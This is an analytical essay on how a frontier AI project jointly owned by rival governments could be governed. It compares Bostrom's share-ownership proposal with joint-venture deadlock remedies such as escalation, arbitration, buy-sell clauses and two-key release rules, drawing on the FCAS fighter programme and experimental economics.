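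In a letter to the venture's chief executive, the Democratic senator Markey (2026) questioned whether the safeguards could work. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Reviewers would also have to distinguish a change that makes the feed more profitable from one that quietly favours a political message. If ByteDance sent a harmful change labelled as an urgent security fix, Markey wrote, the venture would have to install it unchecked or leave its users exposed during the review. Markey also asked which side designs and trains the models, and whether any data flows back to ByteDance.

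Markey gave no evidence that ByteDance had manipulated the feed since the deal, and the venture's control of the servers is a real safeguard because the venture can refuse an update. However, Congress was still seeking answers in late 2026. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported that TikTok's US security chief was due to testify in September, but the company pulled out. Its representatives are now due to attend a public House committee meeting on 15 December, according to *The Information* (Kommersant, 2026), which is based on reporting by the American outlet of that name.

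A parent that received finished weights from a pooled project's contractor would have the same difficulty, but worse. It could run the model in its own data centre and switch it off, but it would depend on the contractor for the next version. Retraining the model on its own data might not remove everything the contractor had put in. TikTok's reviewers can at least read source code, whereas researchers only partly understand what a model's weights do.

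### Bostrom's case for shares in existing companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting companies develop AGI while people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would avoid creating a new international body. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

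Different classes of share would separate profits from votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. If a company issued one million A shares, 100,000 B shares and 2,000 C shares, the C shareholders would have half the votes but receive less than 0.2% of the profits. The company could sell A shares to anyone and reserve the others for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept certain safety rules.

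Bostrom argues that property rights already have courts and long-standing customs behind them, while a treaty organisation would be slow to set up and untested. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure by the state. Share ownership is very unequal, but a project owned by the US government alone would exclude about 96% of the world's population. Bostrom compares the model with other realistic options and concedes that China might continue its own AGI projects even if it invested heavily in American ones.

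The proposal does little to give foreign owners operational control. Bostrom points out that the US government has great control over defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, usually without owning any of their shares. The government is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what they may tell foreigners and places its own staff in their factories. It can also limit foreign investors' voting rights and the information they receive. The government would have the same powers over an AGI company, and a foreign fund with 20% of the shares could not use its votes to remove them.

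Bostrom therefore adds protections from outside company law, including data centres in several countries and a shutdown system that would work only if enough governments acted together. With these additions, the model starts to resemble the treaty projects it was meant to replace and shares some of their weaknesses. Bostrom also expects that if AI advances very quickly, regulation won't keep up and more will depend on the judgement of the individuals in key positions. That would make operational control matter even more relative to shares and votes.

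For a mid-sized country, the choice depends on whether a say in the project is worth years of negotiation. Under MacAskill's plan, a founder such as New Zealand would get just under 2% of the equity on an equal split, one of nine votes in the count of founders, and one part of the key. The same stake in the kind of company Bostrom proposes would pay similar profits without the negotiation, but New Zealand would have no special say over whether the company released a dangerous model.

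## Deadlock and break-up

MacAskill's plan avoids most ties by giving the United States a majority of the votes. Goldstein and Salib propose a lab with two parents of roughly equal standing, but their essay includes no rule for settling a disagreement between the parents.

Many companies accept the risk of deadlock when they form a 50:50 joint venture, in which each parent normally appoints half the directors. Suppose one parent wants the venture to spend $200 million on a new production line and the other wants the money paid out as dividends. The vote ends in a tie, so the venture keeps its old line while competitors buy new ones. Both parents have kept to the contract, so neither has grounds to sue.

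### How equal owners decide

Equal ownership is common and doesn't seem to shorten a venture's life. *Who's in Charge?* (2020), by Ankura, a consultancy that advises on joint ventures, reports that among the 600 largest ventures formed since 1990, those split 50:50 were the most common type and lasted longer on average than the others. The article also cites a 1991 analysis of 49 cross-border ventures, which found that equal ones were more likely to achieve what their parents wanted. But a long life is weak evidence of good decisions, because parents who can't agree on a strategy may also be unable to agree on a sale.

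Ankura also read 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures and checked who had to approve 38 kinds of decision. Almost all the agreements required both parents to approve most of the important decisions, from the annual budget to the admission of a new partner. They provided much less help if the parents disagreed.

| What the agreement provides for | Share of the 30 agreements |
|---|---|
| Passing the dispute up to more senior people | 80% |
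| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| Rules for particular disputes, such as carrying over last year's budget | 43% |
| A buy-out or dissolution if the deadlock lasts | 27% |
| Non-binding mediation | 17% |

Ankura sells advice on writing such contracts, so it has an interest in finding them inadequate. But a survey by another consultancy, BCG, also suggests that unclear rules do harm. *The Board Can Make or Break a Joint Venture* (Gore-Randall and Daniel, 2026) reports that in as many as one in three failed ventures, some of the problems could be traced to how the board worked, including a lack of clear decision rights.

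### Escalation to the parents

Most joint venture contracts start with escalation, in which the venture's directors pass the dispute to senior executives of the parent companies, who can trade a concession in the venture for something they want elsewhere. In a pooled project the parents are governments, so a serious dispute would soon reach presidents and prime ministers. They have far more to trade than a chief executive, but little time, and nobody above them can take over if they fail.

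The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European fighter programme, got stuck in this way. France and Germany launched it in 2017 as a partnership of equals, though not as a jointly owned company, and Spain joined later. The French manufacturer Dassault was to lead work on the fighter jet, and Airbus on the drones that would fly with it. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026) describes years of argument over who was in charge, who could see sensitive technology and who would own new inventions.

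Escalating the dispute to political leaders worked the first time. RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis by a London defence think tank, says they stepped in around 2022 and got the companies to agree on work shares and on access to each other's existing technology. In 2025 neither company submitted its bid for the next phase. Ministers could not resolve the dispute that summer and autumn and referred it to their leaders, who promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one. Another attempt failed in April 2026. On 8 June the two governments abandoned the joint fighter, and the French presidency said Germany saw no way to put more pressure on the companies.

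The leaders had less reason to compromise by then. Germany had a much larger defence budget than in 2017 and no longer needed French goodwill for a joint tank project, according to RUSI. A parent in a pooled AI project could also become less willing to compromise if its position outside the project improved.

The equal split may itself have been a mistake. Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS, quoted in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026), blames the two governments for choosing a 50/50 division under French leadership without asking whether it could work. He would have given Dassault more of the fighter because it had more expertise. An AI lab split equally between its parents would have the same problem if one side's researchers were clearly better at training large models.

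### Casting votes and outside experts

A casting vote lets one parent decide when the votes are equal. Some ventures divide this power by subject. When Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan formed Raízen in 2010, each owned half of the main businesses, but Shell had 51% of the votes in fuel distribution and Cosan had 51% in biofuels. In other ventures, the parents take turns. Ankura describes a chemical venture in the Middle East whose parents appoint the chair in alternate years. The chair has the casting vote on capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million.

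*Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks* (Nadorff and McNeal, 2020) reports a common objection to taking turns as chair: each parent may stall an important decision until its own turn comes. This matters more for an AI lab, which makes a few very large decisions, than for a chemical plant, which approves many small projects. If the lab finished a model in November and China was due to take the chair in January, Chinese directors would have an incentive to find fault with the November test results.

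Dividing power by subject suits a joint lab better. Goldstein and Salib already plan an American and a Chinese version of each model, so each government could have the final say on how its version handles political topics. But both versions would come from one base model, and the parents would still have to agree on when to train it, how large to make it and how to protect it.

Parents can also ask an outside expert to decide. An aerospace and defence venture described in Ankura's article appointed an independent director only to decide whether a business opportunity fell within the venture's agreed scope. An AI project could use experts for similarly narrow questions, such as whether a model had helped testers design a pathogen. An expert can't settle whether a known risk is worth taking, because the parents may agree on all the facts and still want different things.

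Finding the expert would also be hard. Nadorff and McNeal note that partners often can't agree on somebody impartial, and that outsiders may not know the business well enough. Many of the people who could judge a frontier model have worked for an American or a Chinese lab. Someone from a third country would need access to the model and the methods behind it, which would create another way for them to leak.

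### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parents agree in advance to accept the decision of one or more private judges, who hear both sides. In one version, often called baseball arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the parents' two proposals without changing it. This gives both parents a reason to make a moderate proposal, since the arbitrator will probably reject an extreme one. Only one of Ankura's 30 agreements used it.

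Companies obey arbitrators because their assets can be seized if they refuse, but great powers don't face that threat, and both the United States and China have defied rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful. The United States had withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, declared the ruling void.

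The Nicaragua and South China Sea cases both concerned national security, as a dispute over a frontier model probably would. Governments comply with many rulings on trade and borders, and a ruling can help a leader who wants to give way without seeming weak. But the Nicaragua case took more than two years and the South China Sea case three and a half, which would be too long for a lab waiting for permission to train a model.

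### Buying the other parent out

If nothing else works, one parent can buy the other's share. Under a buy-sell clause, one parent names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, so they don't need a valuer.

Suppose a venture would be worth $10 billion to either parent as sole owner. The table shows what each parent would have after a sale at each of three prices.

| Price named for half | What the other parent does | Parent that named the price has | Other parent has |
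|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Buys | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| $5 billion | Buys or sells | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $6 billion | Sells | $4 billion | $6 billion |

The parent that names the price does best by naming a fair one, but only if each parent has enough money to buy the other out. If the other parent could raise only $3 billion, a price of $3.1 billion would force it to sell, and the richer parent would end up with $6.9 billion.

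#### Why owners rarely use the clause

Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, asked why owners so seldom trigger these clauses. They cite a survey of American property investment trusts in which all 33 respondents put such clauses in their agreements, but 82% rarely or never used them.

Part of the answer is that a partner who names a fair price gives away half the gain. In the paper's simplest example, a business is worth nothing while two partners share it and $2 to a single owner. If one partner names a price of $1 under the clause, each ends up with $1. A partner who can make one final offer does better with an ordinary offer to buy the other partner's half for a penny, because the other partner would get nothing by refusing.

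Unequal information makes the clause even less attractive. If only one partner knows what the business is worth, the other can't safely name a price, because the informed partner will buy if the price is too low and sell if it is too high. In the paper's model, the uninformed partner never chooses to use the clause. The informed partner uses it only if the business's value is in a middle range and the gain from separating is fairly small.

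Brooks and colleagues tested this on 116 students at the University of Alberta. Each pair shared a business that had a three-quarters chance of being worth 150 tokens and was otherwise worth 400. A sole owner would gain another 100. One player made a single offer, at one of six permitted prices, to buy, to sell, or to let the other player choose between the two. If the other player refused a simple offer to buy or to sell, they remained co-owners.

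A player who didn't know the value could name a buy-sell price of 125, half of what the cheaper business was worth to a sole owner. That would bring in exactly 125 tokens, because an informed partner would snap up the more valuable business at the same price. Offering only to buy, for 105, was worth more on average:

0.75 × (250 − 105) + 0.25 × 200 = 158.75

The informed partner should accept this offer if the business is worth 150. If it is worth 400, the informed partner should refuse, which leaves each partner with half of the 400. The players mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

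| Who knew the value | Buy-sell offers, as a share of all offers | Pairs still stuck together: low value | Pairs still stuck together: high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 6–9% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the player who answered | 16% | 24% | 51% |
| Only the player who made the offer | 28–38% | 26% | 39% |

The theory predicted no buy-sell offers in this game, so players who knew the value were fairer, or more cautious, than it assumed. It also predicted that pairs who both knew the value would always separate, but about 15% stayed together, probably because some players rejected offers they found unfair. The experiment shows that hidden information can keep partners together even when both would gain from separating. The players were students playing for about $17, so the results can't show how governments would bargain over a frontier lab.

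The brewer Carlsberg also avoided using its clause. It shared a Russian beer venture with Scottish & Newcastle and could have named a price for the other half. Instead, in 2007 it joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. The venture's chairman said Carlsberg hoped to get the Russian business "on the cheap", and the takeover went through in 2008 after months of costly negotiation, according to Brooks and colleagues.

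#### Who should name the price

A contract or a court could require the better-informed owner to name the price. That owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so a false price could cost it money. In *Irreconcilable Differences*, Landeo and Spier (2014) tested three rules, under which the informed owner named the price, the uninformed owner named it, or both bid in an auction. The division was most equal when the informed owner had to name the price, according to their summary, *Judicial Resolution of Business Deadlock*.

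Most real shotgun clauses don't specify which partner must name the price. In *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013), Landeo and Spier had 36 students share businesses worth between 400 and 1,000 tokens, plus 200 under a single owner. In theory, a player who didn't know the business's value but named the best possible price could expect 375 tokens, while the informed partner could expect 525. If the informed player named the price, both could expect 450, so each would rather wait for the other to do it.

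When either player could go first, neither did in 24% of cases, so the deadlock continued. Uninformed players earned 389 tokens on average, compared with 453 when the informed player had to name the price. Equal splits fell from 28% to 10%. The study had only one session for each rule, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

In a joint AI lab, it would be unclear which parent should go first. The parent whose staff ran the training would know more about the next model, but the other might know more about its own secret research, which affects how much the joint lab is worth to it. Landeo and Spier want a judge to decide based on the facts, but no judge has that power over two governments.

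### Selling half of a model

Even with equal information, a buy-sell clause works only if one parent is willing to sell. A joint venture often has a natural buyer, such as the parent that operates the asset or owns the core technology, according to Hamilton Locke's *New Energy Expert Insights*. A lab shared by rival powers would have two natural buyers, so neither might be willing to sell.

Suppose each government would want at least $2 trillion for its half and could raise at most $1 trillion. A government that named $1 trillion could have to sell its half for much less than it wanted, and one that named $2 trillion might have to buy and be unable to pay. Neither would name a price, and hiring a valuer wouldn't help, because the problem is what each government is prepared to give up.

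The buyer also can't be sure that the seller hasn't kept a copy of the model. Suppose the earlier $10 billion venture is an AI lab that is worth only $6 billion to its owner if the other parent still has the model. A hidden copy is worth $3 billion to whoever keeps it. If a parent names $5 billion, sells and secretly keeps a copy, it ends up with $8 billion, while the buyer has paid $5 billion and owns a lab worth $6 billion. A careful buyer would therefore pay much less, and would be especially suspicious of a partner who seemed happy to sell.

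The clause could still work if both parents assumed that the seller would keep a copy of the model. With the same numbers, the seller would get the price plus $3 billion and the buyer $6 billion minus the price, so the fair price would be $1.5 billion. But the parents would be trading the data centres and the staff's contracts, and both would keep the model.

Liquidating the lab would probably also leave each parent with the model, unless strong encryption had prevented copying from the start. When a manufacturing venture closes, the parents sell the machines and divide the money. An AI lab could sell its chips, though American export rules might exclude Chinese buyers. Selling the weights to a third party would be a deliberate leak by both parents. They could agree to delete the weights instead, but neither could prove that it had deleted every copy.

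### How much time a dispute uses

A slow remedy for deadlock may suit an oil field that will produce for 30 years. Nadorff and McNeal's model clause for energy companies allows time for notice, an expert's opinion, mediation and several rounds of talks before the parents make sealed bids for each other's shares. The time limits add up to 225 days. Nadorff and McNeal chose long periods to encourage a friendly settlement, but they suggest that some clients may want shorter ones.

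Suppose a pooled project is six months ahead of its nearest outside competitor, which continues at its usual pace. The lead that remains after a dispute is

lead left = lead before − length of dispute × share of progress lost

If a three-month dispute stops all work, the project loses half its lead. The full 225-day procedure would use up the lead and leave the project about six weeks behind. If the parents disagree only about releasing a finished model, research can continue. A three-month dispute that slows progress by a quarter would delay the project by a little over three weeks.

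A lead also gives the parents time for caution. Forethought argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is advancing very fast, and its plan funds unusually large training runs partly to make such pauses feasible. If the parents spend that time arguing about where to build a data centre, they cannot use it for safety tests. A dispute would do much less harm if every outside developer had stopped training frontier models, as the plan intends.

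### When the parents want a deadlock

Deadlock can also prevent a serious mistake. In American missile silos, two officers must turn their keys at the same time to launch a missile, so that one person can't start a nuclear war. A pooled project could similarly require both parents to approve a large training run or a model release. Business partners often want the same protection. Ankura thinks the negotiators of 50:50 ventures care more about protecting their own side's rights than about avoiding deadlock.

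The benefit depends on how often each parent makes mistakes. Suppose that each has an 80% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and that their judgements are independent.

| Who must approve | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One parent | 20% | 10% |
| Both parents | 4% | 19% |

Requiring two keys to release a model makes a dangerous release much less likely, but nearly doubles the chance of holding back a safe model. This trade-off is worthwhile if a dangerous release could kill many people and a wrongful delay would last a few months. It is less favourable if a competitor with lower standards would use those months to release its own model.

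The parents' judgements wouldn't be independent if both relied on the same test results from the same staff. If the tests missed a danger, both would probably approve. Requiring both parents to approve works best if each government has its own testers and lets them examine the model directly. A parent could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to get a larger share of the chips, and its refusal would look the same from outside.

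### Halt or continue?

A two-key rule also has to specify whether the project halts or continues while the parents disagree. If it halts unless both agree to continue, the parent that wants to stop can do so by withholding consent. If it continues unless both agree to halt, the parent that wants to continue can keep it running the same way.

For example, suppose the United States values a proposed training run at $6 billion, while China thinks the run's risks would cost it $4 billion. If the default is to halt, the United States could pay China $5 billion to agree, leaving each $1 billion better off. If the default is to continue, the run goes ahead without any payment, so the United States gains $6 billion and China loses $4 billion. The run takes place in both cases, but changing the default from halting to continuing shifts $5 billion from China to the United States.

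This assumes that China would accept money as compensation for a danger to its security. If it wouldn't, the default also determines whether the run takes place.

A halt may suit one parent for reasons unrelated to risk. If the joint lab stopped, the United States could move researchers to its large commercial data centres, whereas China has far fewer chips to fall back on. An American government could therefore object on safety grounds and wait while its own companies caught up with the lab. If the default were instead to continue, the parent whose staff ran the machines could ignore objections until training ended.

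Many business contracts are written to keep the venture running during a deadlock. Of Ankura's 30 agreements, 30% carry over the previous year's budget if the board can't agree on a new one, sometimes with an increase for inflation. A chemical plant can run for a year on last year's budget. But if competing labs were tripling their compute every year, an AI project on a carried-over budget would fall to a third of their level, so carrying over the budget would in effect slowly halt the project.

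The parents could choose different defaults for different decisions. Releasing weights is irreversible, so that decision should wait until both agree. Running an existing model, repairing security flaws and testing for danger could continue, because stopping them might cause harm. Training the next model is harder to classify, because the parents can reverse it by deleting the weights only if nobody has copied them. So the safer default is probably to halt before a run starts and to limit how long a halt can last without evidence of danger.

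Some joint ventures have a "sole risk" clause, which lets one parent make an investment alone if it pays for it and bears any losses. Ankura found such clauses in 12% of 50:50 ventures. This works for an extra oil well, but if one parent released a dangerous model alone, the harm could reach the other parent, whatever the contract's liability terms.

### Leaving with the same weights

Suppose the parents can't settle their dispute and separate, each with a complete copy of the current model. The joint lab had 100,000 chips and needed six months to train the next model. Its nearest competitor also has 100,000 chips and is six months behind.

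If the parents divide the chips equally and each needs the same amount of computing as before, each will take 12 months to train its next model. The competitor will also finish its equivalent model in month 12. Both parents will still have the old model, but they will have lost their lead by splitting the chips.

The two sides are unlikely to remain equal. Suppose the American side adds 150,000 chips from commercial data centres, giving it 200,000, and the Chinese side can't add any. The Americans finish their next model in three months, and the Chinese side still needs 12. Two governments that shared the best model when they separated could therefore finish their next models nine months apart. The gap would be larger if most of the experienced researchers had also gone to the American side.

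If a factory has two production lines that each make 100,000 cars a year, the parents can take one line each and still make 200,000 cars between them, though they may make fewer at first if one parent needs to build a new paint shop. By contrast, when parents divide an AI lab, each leaves with a full copy of the model but only half the resources needed to build its replacement.

FCAS is closer to a factory joint venture than to an AI lab, because a partner that left could not easily continue alone. RUSI concludes that neither France nor Germany could probably build the new fighter with its present national capabilities. France knows how to design the aircraft and its engine but is short of money, while Germany has more money but has not developed a fighter of its own since 1945. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) notes that the manufacturers had talked about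 developing the fighter separately. They still argued for years before the governments gave up, partly because leaving meant starting again or finding new partners. The parents of an AI lab could run the model they had built together as soon as they left.

### Would easy exit make partners calmer?

The ability to leave protects a partner from hold-up. A parent can be pushed only as far as

largest concession = value of staying − value of leaving

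If staying is worth 10 to a parent and leaving without the model is worth 3, its partner could demand concessions worth up to 7. If the parent can take a full copy, so that leaving is worth 8, any demand above 2 would make it leave. Because each parent knows the other can leave, both have a reason to limit their demands.

Easy exit could also make both parents nervous, because the one that leaves first can choose the moment, recall its researchers before the other is ready and send the next delivery of chips to its own data centre. The table gives invented values for one parent, and the other's are the same.

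| | Other parent stays | Other parent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| This parent stays | 10 | 4 |
| This parent leaves | 8 | 6 |

Both parents do best if both stay. With these values, a parent should leave first if it thinks the chance that the other will leave is above one half. If easier exit raises the value of leaving first from 8 to 9, that threshold falls to one third. Easier exit protects a parent from hold-up, but it also makes that parent quicker to act on a suspicion, and its partner, knowing this, has more reason to be suspicious too.

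In most industrial ventures, the partner that stays behind has time to respond, since a new factory takes years to build. In AI, the first few months after a break-up could determine who has the next model. That probably makes easy exit more dangerous between rival states than between companies, and more dangerous for the United States and China than for allies who would keep trading with and defending one another after the project ended.

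Easy exit weakens the two-key rule as well. A parent that wants to release a model but can't get its partner's approval could leave with a copy and release it alone. The veto works only while that parent values staying in the venture more than releasing the model. MacAskill's split encryption makes such an exit harder, but if a member can't take the model with it, its partner can more easily extract concessions from it.

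Giving both parents every finished model at the same time, as Goldstein and Salib's plan implies, would remove one reason to leave first. The parents would still compete for researchers and chips. A contract could require 90 days' notice before either withdrew, which would give them time to negotiate. But the parent that received the notice could also use those 90 days to copy the research logs and recall its staff.
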